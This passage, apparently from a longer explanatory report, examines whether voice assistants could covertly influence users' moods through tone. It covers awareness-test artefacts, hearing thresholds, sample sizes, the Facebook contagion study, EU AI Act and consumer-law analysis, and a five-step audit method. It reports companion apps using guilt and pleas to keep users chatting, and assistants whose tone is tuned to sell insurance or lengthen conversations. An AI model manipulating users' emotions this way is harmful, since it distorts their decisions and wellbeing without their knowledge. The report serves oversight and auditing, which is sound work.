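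The cause is regression to the mean. Very low scores on a noisy test are partly due to bad luck. That luck does not carry over to the other measure, so the low scorers, as a group, come out closer to average on it. If awareness and response correlate at *r*, a group with below-average awareness should be only *r* times as far below average in its response, measured in standard deviations. In the simulation, *r* was 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores was 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, so its expected response was only 0.36 standard deviations below average.

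The worse the awareness test, the more convincing a false finding of unnoticed influence looks. Shanks gives the extreme case of a test no better than a coin toss, which would label about half the participants "unaware" at random. Those participants would show the same effect as everyone else.

Tests of awareness are often too weak to detect it. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments on implicit learning, in which people seem to pick up a pattern without knowing it. None of the experiments found significant awareness on its own, but pooling their results did reveal it (*d* = 0.16). On average, each experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

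Excluding individual trials instead of people has the same weakness. A researcher who kept only the clips that the cautious listener called normal would keep 69% of the altered ones, even though this listener hears the alteration as well as the other two do. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer make a similar argument from the theory behind d′ and call this kind of selection a sampling fallacy.

Researchers disagree about how much of the published evidence this undermines. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin argue in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021) that Shanks overestimates the artefact, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends Shanks against them. Yaron and colleagues accept the criticism but think researchers can correct for the artefact. Their method estimates how large an effect misclassified people alone could produce, then checks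 whether the observed effect is larger. In real data, two of five originally significant effects remained significant under this method, and none did under most of the other corrections they tried.

In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, hearing their own voice altered affected only people who hadn't detected the change. The artefact is unlikely to explain this, because anyone wrongly counted as unaware would have weakened the result. It is a more serious concern in the experiment by Arias and colleagues, where a single rating decided whether a listener had "missed" a smile.

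### The opposite mistake

Researchers can reduce the artefact by excluding anyone who might have noticed, but a strict rule also removes people who noticed nothing. A listener who only guesses will score above 50% nearly half the time, so keeping only people who score 50% or lower discards nearly half of the truly unaware. The Many Smiles Collaboration lost 46% of its participants by excluding anyone who suspected its hypothesis.

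*Avoiding pitfalls* (Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues, 2021) proposes counting people as unaware only when a Bayes factor gives positive evidence that they know nothing. This addresses the objection that a non-significant result proves little. But when Yaron and colleagues applied the method to 19 existing datasets, at most one participant counted as unaware in 15 of them.

Researchers would be safer not selecting participants by their awareness. They could use separate listeners to find a change of tone that nobody can hear reliably, then use that change in the mood experiment and keep every participant. But people's hearing varies, and a change too small for the best listeners to notice may be too small to affect anyone. In *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room*, Morey considers it more promising to model how an effect varies across the whole range of awareness than to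 concentrate on people with almost none.

Researchers could also control awareness directly by telling a random half of the listeners that software has brightened the voice. If the bright voice raised mood less among those who were told, this would be good evidence that people are more open to influence when they don't know about the change, since chance, not hearing or attentiveness, would decide who was told. Informed listeners may also give the answers they think the researchers want, but that would usually make the effect look larger in their group, so a smaller effect there would be even more convincing.

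### How small a change can listeners hear?

Hearing experiments give a rough idea of how small a change in sound must be to count as subtle. Most of them measure a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that listeners detect at some fixed rate, such as 75% of the time.

The smallest pitch change listeners can notice depends on the kind of speech. *Preferences for Very Low and Very High Voice Pitch in Humans* (Re, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012) used a series of vowels. *Difficulties Experienced by Older Listeners in Utilizing Voice Cues for Speaker Discrimination* (Zaltz and Kishon-Rabin, 2022) used three-word Hebrew sentences and altered the pitch, the resonances of the vocal tract, or both. *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech* (Quené, 2007) measured how well listeners notice changes in speed. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* (Caswell-Midwinter and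 Whitmer, 2019) tested how well people with hearing loss notice changes in loudness, using short English sentences amplified to suit each listener.

| What changed | Smallest change heard | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of vowels (Re and colleagues) | 4.1%, or 70 cents | 8 students |
| Pitch of a short sentence (Zaltz and Kishon-Rabin) | 118 cents | 50 adults, 15 of them over 64 |
| Pitch and resonances of a short sentence together (Zaltz and Kishon-Rabin) | 62 cents | The same 50 |
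| Speed (Quené) | About 5% | Not comparable by number |
| Loudness (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer) | 2 decibels | 41 adults with hearing loss |

Most people can hear a pitch change of 25 cents between steady notes, but pitch changes are harder to hear in speech. By these figures, many listeners would miss DAVID's happy shift of 50 cents if it changed only the pitch. However, Zaltz and Kishon-Rabin's results suggest that listeners combine pitch with other cues. Older adults needed changes about twice as large as young adults did.

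A newer estimate for pitch is higher still, but less reliable. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, had 20 people compare versions of a Mandarin sentence. It took a change of roughly one to two semitones before they answered "different" 85% of the time. The 18 pitch steps and 18 resonance steps for each of two speakers account for all 72 trials, so apparently no pair was identical. Without identical pairs, researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate, so they can't tell whether listeners heard a difference or tended to answer "different" regardless.

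Changes in brightness are harder to hear than changes in loudness, at least for people with impaired hearing. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's listeners needed a boost of 6.8 decibels to notice a difference when only the high frequencies, which contribute most to a bright sound, were raised. Those with poorer high-frequency hearing tended to need more.

Unlike the listeners in these tests, an assistant's users aren't comparing two versions, so a change probably has to be larger for them to notice it. Even a clearly audible change can go unnoticed, which psychologists call change deafness. *The fundamental frequencies of our own voice* (Neamaalkassis, Boubenec and colleagues, 2025) lists speech, music and everyday sounds among the areas where researchers have studied change deafness. Its own experiment used pure tones, so it can't show how often this happens with an assistant.

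A user who hears a change has little reason to suspect anything. People's voices vary constantly, and Quené notes that speakers typically vary their speed by more than the smallest change listeners can hear. A user may attribute a livelier voice to a software update or a better connection. A company trying to influence moods without arousing suspicion would therefore have little reason to use the faintest changes, which are likely to have the weakest effects.

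### How many people an experiment needs

Even with a perfect test of awareness, an experiment may be too small to detect the change in mood. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each.

The rule follows from how much averages vary by chance. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference, *d*, has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 15.7/*d*², which rounds to 16/*d*².

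| True effect (*d*) | Change on a 100-point mood scale with a standard deviation of 20 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 points | About 390 |
| 0.1 | 2 points | About 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 1 point | About 6,300 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, and exclusions increase that number further. Researchers looking for an effect of 0.1 would have to recruit about 2,900 people per group if they expected to exclude the same share of participants as the Many Smiles Collaboration did.

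If each person is tested with both voices and their two mood ratings correlate at 0.5, an experiment needs about 785 people in total to detect an effect of 0.1, instead of the 3,140 needed when each person hears only one voice. But people who hear both voices can compare them, so they are more likely to notice the difference and guess what the study is about. This makes the design poorly suited to testing an influence that people don't notice.

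### Small shifts in large populations

An effect too small for most laboratories to find could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose moods follow a bell curve and 10% of an assistant's users fall below some threshold for low mood, which puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below average. If a duller voice lowers everyone's mood by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.18 below the new average, and about 11.9% of users fall below it. Among 10 million users, roughly 190,000 more people would be below the threshold.

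The number is less alarming than it sounds, because each of those people moved only 2 points on a 100-point scale, from just above an arbitrary line to just below it. A shift of 0.03, the lower estimate of how much copying a smile or tone changes mood, would put about 54,000 more people below the line.

The figure also depends on the shift lasting. In the one experiment on smiling that measured duration, the effect was gone after five minutes. If each user talked to the assistant three times a day, and each conversation lowered their mood for five minutes, their mood would be lowered for 15 minutes of a 16-hour waking day. At any waking moment, about 3,000 extra people would be below the threshold, rather than 190,000.

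Habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, could reduce the effect further. A user who hears the same dull voice every morning may come to treat it as neutral, though this would be less likely if the voice changed from day to day. No published study appears to have measured whether people stop responding emotionally to an assistant's tone. Repeated small effects might also build up in some users, for example if a slightly lower mood made them less likely to call a friend. The ChatGPT trial found almost no difference in loneliness between its two voices after four weeks, which gives little support to either large or accumulating effects.

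### What Facebook could detect

In the best-known case of a company detecting an effect too small for outsiders to find, the effect came from written words. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, both affiliated with Cornell University, report an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users.

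For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from these people's News Feeds, the stream of updates from their friends. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word, then counted such words in the users' own posts.

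In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand (*d* = 0.02) and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts showed the reverse pattern. By the 16/*d*² rule, reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000 people in each group, and the experiment had about 155,000.

Kramer and colleagues report the smallest of their four effects as *d* = 0.001, and they also use this figure to argue that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale. It looks like a mistake, because calculating *d* from the test statistic they report for that effect gives about 0.01, and the same calculation reproduces their other three figures. Detecting an effect of 0.001 reliably would have taken some 16 million people per group.

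The researchers conclude that emotions spread between users "without their awareness", but they measured neither emotion nor awareness. They didn't ask users how they felt or whether their feeds had seemed different. Word counts are a crude measure of emotion, since "not happy" contains a positive word. The researchers point out that the software's counts correlate with other measures of well-being, but people may also adopt the tone of those around them without feeling any different, as they might in a library.

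Copying alone could explain why people who saw fewer negative posts became more positive, though Kramer and colleagues argue that it can't. Hiding negative posts raises the share of positive posts in a feed, so people who merely copied the mix they saw would also have written more positively.

A company that makes a voice assistant would have the same measurement problem. If it split 10 million users into two groups, it could detect a difference of about 0.002 standard deviations in anything it recorded for all of them. It could easily record how long they talked, which words they used or how their voices sounded. None of these measures mood directly, so a company that relied on them might learn how to keep people talking without learning how they felt.

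The experiment also drew criticism because the users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. Kramer and colleagues took users' agreement to Facebook's Data Use Policy, which is required to join, as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that its rules for research on people did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended publishing the paper and noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on consent. But he was concerned that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

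Researchers outside such companies can avoid the ethical problem by observing people without changing what they see. Ferrara and Yang (2015) objected in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* that experiments like Facebook's manipulate content on a huge scale with unknown consequences. They instead followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared the emotions in the posts these users saw with those in the posts they wrote. They used a statistical model to allow for some other reasons the two might match. But friends often share interests and react to the same events, and without random assignment it is hard to rule out every such explanation.

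## Is it illegal to influence users this way?

Influencing users this way can be illegal in the European Union, but only in serious cases. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if significant harm is likely to follow. Making users a little happier or sadder does not violate this ban.

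Companies that break the EU AI Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined, so lawyers rely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

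### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

The ban covers both companies that supply an AI system and companies that use one. An authority has to establish all four elements: a forbidden technique, a material distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision and significant harm.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission describes subliminal stimuli as too brief or subtle to notice. Its audio examples are sounds or spoken messages that a system plays very quietly or hides behind other sounds. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains that the idea comes from advertising and that EU media law already bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual commercials. An assistant's tone doesn't fit the Commission's examples well, because users can hear the voice clearly. But the Commission also writes that people may be unaware of the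 influence, "how it works, or its effects". Under that wording, a cheerful voice might count as subliminal if users noticed the cheerfulness but not its effect on their choices.

The ban's category of manipulative techniques fits tone of voice better. One of the Commission's examples is background audio that alters people's mood, for instance by making them anxious, and so influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm. A tense voice could have the same effect. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist.

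The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate from their training data, or because human feedback rewards it. A voice that came to sound more anxious in training because anxious voices sold more could therefore fall under the ban. If the manipulative behaviour is incidental, the ban does not apply as long as the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

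Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A worried tone might count as deceptive if it suggested a danger that didn't exist, although the Commission's example of a deceptive voice is much more blatant. In that example, a chatbot impersonates a friend or relative to carry out a scam.

The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission takes this to mean a substantial impairment, not a minor influence. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. They can act before anyone's behaviour has changed, but they need a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, based partly on existing scientific knowledge. Any case about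 tone would be difficult to make, because the earlier estimates for a copied smile or copied speech were 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations, which hardly amounts to a substantial impairment.

Those estimates also concern mood, but the article requires a decision by the user, and feeling gloomier after a call without doing anything differently is not a decision.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. The effect on each individual must be material and significant, so a large number of users can't make up for a tiny effect on each. The 190,000 extra people below the low-mood threshold in the earlier example would probably not count, since the duller voice shifted each person's mood only slightly.

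The article's wording also suggests that the harm must result from the decision. If so, low mood that a dull voice causes directly would not count. The Commission is not entirely consistent about this, since it also refers to harm caused by the techniques themselves.

### A warm voice and an anxious one

Two hypothetical assistants show how the elements might apply. One has a warm tone that makes conversations longer. The other, an insurer's assistant, describes the company's policies accurately but sounds more worried whenever a customer hesitates to buy.

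| Element | Warm tone, longer conversations | Anxious tone, insurance sales |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | Doubtful, though more likely if the company tuned the voice to keep people talking | Probably met, because it resembles the example of audio that makes people anxious |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably not met, because the known effect is small | Possibly met, if the tone leads people to buy |
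| Impaired decision | Probably not met | Possibly met, if the voice implies a false danger or rushes the customer |
| Significant harm | Probably not met for most users, but possible if they become dependent | Depends on the cost and on the customer |

The warm assistant would probably be legal. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban doesn't cover a companion app whose humanlike design and emotional technology make users more engaged, as long as the app isn't likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people with the engaging voice talked to it for 36 seconds a day longer than people with the neutral one, and the two groups ended up about equally lonely.

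In another of the Commission's examples, a companion app could break the law by using emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. The two apps might sound identical, so the legal difference lies mainly in how they affect their users. A company that knew its warm voice was making some heavy users dependent, and did nothing, would be in a much weaker legal position than one whose users just chatted for longer.

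Children have more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but not proof that the person was less able to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a humanlike system whose simulated emotions lead children into unhealthy attachments. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, so a case about lonely adults would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

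The insurer's assistant is at greater legal risk, because the company chose the tone to sell something and customers make a definite decision. An authority would still struggle to show that the tone caused that decision. In the small Mandarin experiment on manipulative voices, an authoritative voice greatly changed what people chose, but exaggerated urgency sometimes provoked resistance. The authority would therefore need evidence about this particular voice, and ideally a comparison with customers who heard the same words in a neutral tone.

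The case might then depend on whether the harm was significant. Someone who pays €8 a month for a policy they can cancel has probably not suffered significant harm, but a retired person who spends their savings on several policies they don't need may have. The Commission mentions unnecessary insurance in its Article 5(1)(b) examples of systems that target older people's reduced cognitive capacity.

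The insurer's legal position would be worse if its assistant secretly detected when customers were worried and tried to sell to them then. The Commission classes a similar practice as manipulation, in which an advertising system covertly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But it considers it lawful persuasion for a system to openly analyse customers' emotions to give them better support.

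### When the assistant reads the user's mood

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which infer emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice or facial expression. These rules matter when an assistant infers how a user feels before choosing its own tone. The Commission explains that concluding from a raised voice that someone is angry counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the raised voice alone does not.

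Whether the rules apply therefore depends on how the assistant works. They don't cover a language model that guesses the user's mood from a transcript, because written words aren't biometric data, but they clearly cover a separate detector that labels the user's voice "sad". Speech-to-speech models are harder to classify because they might answer a trembling voice more gently without producing a label such as "afraid", and it is unclear from the guidelines whether that counts as inferring an emotion.

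Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. These are some of the Commission's examples:

- A call centre may not track its employees' emotions through their voices, but this article does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions.
- An employer may not use a digital assistant to measure how anxious or bored employees are, unless their state poses a specific danger, such as when they operate dangerous machines.
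- A language-learning app may read the emotions of someone who uses it privately, but a school may not require its students to use that app.

The Commission mentions virtual voice assistants that detect customers' emotions for marketing. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't ban them, but the rules on manipulation still apply.

Outside workplaces and schools, companies that use emotion recognition must tell people about it. The European Commission states that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, companies must tell people by the time they first encounter the system. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, lists a wearable device that infers mood among the systems covered. An assistant that inferred mood from a user's voice would presumably need a similar notice. But the company only has to disclose that the assistant reads the user's mood, not that the assistant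 will change its tone in response, or why.

### What changed in 2026 and who enforces the Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the bans on manipulation and emotion recognition in place. It also added two bans that do not affect an ordinary assistant's tone. These apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate intimate images, video or audio of people without their consent, and to those that generate child sexual abuse material.

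The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, so companies will have to assess and manage its risks and keep it under human oversight. The amendment did postpone these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Assistants already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

The European Union also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. These would include ChatGPT's voice mode. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and give access to it. A national authority would usually supervise an insurer that built an assistant on another company's model.

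National authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that nobody had announced any enforcement. Courts have therefore had little chance to test how the Commission interprets the conditions under which the bans apply.

### Consumer law and companion chatbots

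European consumer law may pose a greater legal risk to the insurer than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission points out that the directive has no threshold of significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if the way a company presents it distorts the consumer's decision. An authority could argue that a frightened voice makes a true statement about burglary misleading. A separate directive also requires insurers to act honestly and in their customers' best interests.

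The warm assistant is less likely to break consumer law, but it still could. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission counts continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a commercial decision. By analogy, staying in a conversation could be one too. An authority would still have to show that the warmth was misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair, and most friendly voices are not.

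In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under the Commission's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, so a change of mood alone would rarely qualify. But a small harm to many people can be substantial. If an anxious voice persuaded a million customers to waste $20 each, US law could count the total harm more easily than Article 5 could.

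New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both mainly require operators to make clear that the companion isn't human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither regulates tone directly. California's law exempts voice-activated smart speakers, but only if they don't keep up a relationship with the user or produce output likely to cause an emotional response. A speaker with a more expressive voice could therefore lose its exemption. The company would then have to meet the law's requirements, but it wouldn't have to change the voice.

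### Is the threshold of harm too high?

One objection to the AI Act's threshold is that it barely restricts the manipulation of mood. A company could make its assistant sound slightly gloomier to millions of users, perhaps because gloomy users talk for longer, and Article 5 would not apply unless those users made harmful decisions as a result. The threshold also requires evidence that is hard to get, since the Commission acknowledges that psychological harm may build up slowly and is difficult to measure.

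The opposing argument is that every voice has a tone. A ban on any tone that affected people's feelings or choices would cover a health assistant that calms a nervous patient and a navigation system that sounds urgent before a turn. Even a flat voice would affect some users, who would hear it as bored. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

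This is a good argument against lowering the threshold in Article 5, but it doesn't rule out milder rules. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, yet it hasn't outlawed cheerful salespeople, because its test is whether a practice is unfair and likely to change a commercial decision. A disclosure rule could also cover effects on mood. The gloomy assistant differs from ordinary expressive speech because the company chose its tone by measuring how it affected users. The law could require companies to disclose that they do this without banning any tone of voice.

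## How could an outside auditor detect it?

If companies had to disclose how they tune an assistant's voice, somebody would have to check the disclosures. An outside auditor, such as a university laboratory or a consumer organisation, can record an assistant, measure how it sounds and test whether the sound affects people. Finding out why it sounds that way is harder, because the company holds the records. A full audit would take five steps.

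| Step | Data needed | Who holds them | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record scripted conversations | The assistant's replies in many near-identical conversations | Anyone with an account | New accounts may not hear what long-standing users hear |
| 2. Measure the voice | Acoustic measurements and ratings of emotion | The auditor | Emotion classifiers misjudge synthetic voices |
| 3. Compare tones with the words held fixed | The same sentence from different situations | The auditor | Something else may differ too, such as the model |
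| 4. Run a randomised trial | Mood, behaviour and awareness of people who hear each tone | The auditor | The trial may be too small or too unlike real use |
| 5. Inspect the company's records | Style instructions, training rewards, release logs and A/B tests (trials of two versions on random groups of users) | The company | The company may withhold records without outsiders knowing |

### The closest existing audits

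No audit or benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a commercial assistant manipulates people through its tone. Researchers have made more progress in testing what models say. *CogManip* (2026) is a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in longer conversations with language models, and *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits how persuasive models are in everyday conversations. The Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested manipulative voices, but the researchers created those voices themselves, so it isn't evidence of how any company's assistant behaves.

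The best study for an audit of tone to copy is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which tested how six companion apps reply when a user types a goodbye. These apps offer an artificial friend or partner. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies per app, starting a new account or conversation each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier ones.

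Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by using guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

An audit of tone could copy most of this method, but it would need to include conversations in which the user stays. An auditor can recognise a plea not to leave on its own, but can't interpret a slightly lower voice at a goodbye without knowing how the assistant sounds the rest of the time. The people who judge the voice should also not know which situation they are hearing. In the study of goodbyes, two of the researchers classified the replies themselves, and the team had expected Flourish to do better.

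### Step 1: record scripted conversations

The auditor needs pairs of conversations that differ in one respect only. Four pairs would cover the main possibilities:

- The user says the same words in a cheerful voice or a sad one.
- The user says goodbye or asks another question.
- The user hesitates over a purchase or agrees to it.
- The user has a free account or pays for a subscription.

The auditor should use recordings for the simulated user's side, so that the assistant hears the same voice every time. *RoleBreak* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers generated the same user sentences in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices and changed nothing else. The user's tone affected how well a spoken model played its role. Its safety scores, for example, varied by 4.5 points, but the score for emotion in the model's own voice varied by only 0.5. If commercial assistants behave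 similarly, an auditor will need many recordings to find a difference.

Software can hold the conversations, so an auditor can run many of them. *Hear2Act* (2026), a benchmark of whether a user's tone changes what an assistant does, ran 54,240 simulated conversations and compared pairs that differed in one condition.

Paired conversations stop matching once the assistant answers them differently. The auditor should therefore introduce the difference between the two scripts late and analyse only the reply that follows it. The auditor should also alternate between the two versions of the script, because otherwise an update to the assistant halfway through testing would look like an effect of the situation.

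Scripts can also make simulated users speak in fuller sentences than real users do. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, found that about 59% of patients' turns in real calls with a clinical voice agent were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted speech. A realistic simulated user would often just say "Yes" or "OK, bye".

### Step 2: measure the voice

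An auditor can take the acoustic measurements with free software such as Praat and openSMILE, which Ma and colleagues used in *Beyond Words* to measure the pitch, pauses, speed and voice quality of people talking to an assistant. They warn that accents, room acoustics and microphones affect such measurements. Capturing the assistant's audio directly from a phone or computer avoids the effects of the room and the microphone, though the app may still adjust the volume. Loudness is a poor guide to emotion anyway, since its correlation with the score for the intended emotion was only 0.09 across LAION's synthetic clips.

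Classifying the emotion is much harder for software. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, trained the classifier Emotion2vec on human speech. It correctly classified 99.6% of recordings of people speaking in seven emotional tones, but only 15.3% when synthesisers spoke the same sentences, about as many as by guessing. It misclassified every happy and every sad synthesised clip, even though human annotators had removed clips without a clear emotion. Emotion2vec did better on the voices of two OpenAI models, but still classified only 46% and 64% of clips correctly on the same kind of sentence.

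When the classifier was trained on synthetic speech instead, its accuracy rose to 92% on synthetic voices but fell to 15% on the human recordings. An auditor could therefore train a classifier on the assistant's own voice, using clips whose tone listeners have confirmed, but might have to repeat this for each new voice.

General-purpose AI models that accept audio have a different weakness: they tend to infer the tone from the words. When Ge and colleagues tested two of these models, accuracy averaged 73% on recordings whose words usually gave the emotion away, but only about 20% on recordings of people reading the same text in different tones. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *ParaS2S* when they asked such models to judge an assistant's spoken replies. An audit that holds the words fixed would therefore use these models where they are least accurate.

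Some audio language models judge tone better when they can compare recordings. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, gave models a recording of a user and asked which of two replies suited the user's tone. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it heard the same words in both tones and had to match each recording to a reply, it was right 84% of the time. GPT-4o hardly improved, from 54% to 57%. An auditor should therefore present clips in pairs and first check that the chosen model can tell them apart. A newer model isn't necessarily better. In the clinical calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected frustration slightly less well from the audio than from a transcript.

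Human listeners are still the standard, but their judgments vary too. The five listeners in Miller and colleagues' test scored from 62% to 100%, and all three annotators of the clinical calls agreed on 78.5% of the turns. Each clip therefore needs ratings from several people.

The auditor can test the whole procedure by planting changes of known size. Rachman and colleagues' program, DAVID, works on recorded files as well as live speech. An auditor could use it to lower the pitch of some clips by 20, 40 or 70 cents, leave others unaltered, and check whether the measurements and the listeners detect the changes. If they miss the planted changes, then finding no changes in an assistant's voice wouldn't show that there are none.

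### Step 3: compare tones with the words held fixed

The words spoken affect how a voice sounds, so comparing a goodbye with an answer to a question doesn't isolate tone of voice. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) notes that few studies of how assistants respond to users' emotions vary wording and voice independently. An auditor can have the simulated user ask for the same information, such as the time of the appointment, in every version of the conversation, and keep only the replies with identical wording. Asking the assistant to repeat a given sentence is quicker, but it may then use a reading voice that ordinary users never hear.

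A difference in tone is not suspicious by itself. Many assistants are designed to adapt, and researchers often count adaptation as a success. *Sympatheia*, for example, checked that the assistant's prosody followed the specified emotion. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that takes its rhythm partly from the user. If the user pauses often, it adds short pauses to its own speech to sound patient. A user who hesitates before leaving such a system would hear a slower goodbye, even though nobody intended to make them stay. An auditor should therefore match the simulated user's recordings in pitch, speed and pauses across the two situations.

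An auditor can learn more from a tone that changes with the company's interests while the user's needs stay the same. They could test whether the assistant sounds sadder when a user cancels a subscription to the assistant than when they cancel a gym membership, or keener about a product that earns the company a commission than about a similar one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues sorted manipulative voices by whether they emphasise something, persuade people of it or weaken it. Weakening is easy to overlook, so an auditor should also check whether a confident voice turns hesitant when the assistant explains how to get a refund.

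The auditor should write down the expected direction of each difference before listening to any recordings. Otherwise almost any pattern could seem to serve the company, since a sad goodbye might make users stay and a cheerful one might make them come back.

### Step 4: test the tone on people

The first three steps can show that the assistant's tone follows the company's interests, but not that the tone affects anyone. Showing an effect requires a preregistered trial in which randomly assigned groups hear the same words in different tones. For the neutral version, the auditor already has the assistant's recording of the same sentence from the situation in which the company had nothing to gain. This is better than a neutral version that a filter could produce, because both recordings come from the real product and neither has traces of editing.

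De Freitas and colleagues ran a trial of this design with text. The 1,161 adults in their analysis chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The companion sent back one of six prepared replies, and they could leave or keep chatting. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 98 seconds for those who read that the companion wanted to say one more thing. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. A trial of tone should therefore record mood and behaviour separately, because people may stay longer without feeling better.

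To test a voice assistant, the researchers would vary only the tone of the prepared replies and ask participants what they had noticed. Tone alone will probably have a much smaller effect than those pleas, so the trial would need thousands of people. Participants would also be meeting the assistant for the first time, and someone who has talked to it every evening for a year may react differently.

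### Step 5: inspect the company's records

If the tone follows the company's interests and affects people, the company may have requested it in a style instruction, or it may have emerged in training.

Training can shape an assistant's tone. Yang and colleagues built a reward model, an AI model that scores replies, to judge an assistant's words and speaking style together. They then trained a speech-to-speech model to earn high scores, which made its replies about 10% more appropriate than training on examples alone did. Their reward favoured replies that suited the user, but a company could use the same method to reward long conversations. Mistakes in the reward can also affect tone. According to Ge and colleagues, developers of open models often use Emotion2vec's labels as rewards, although it recognises emotion poorly in synthetic speech.

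An auditor would want to know what the reward measured, what style instructions applied to each type of account, and which result decided each release. A/B tests are especially useful for the last question, because *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that platforms usually rely on them when deciding whether to release a change.

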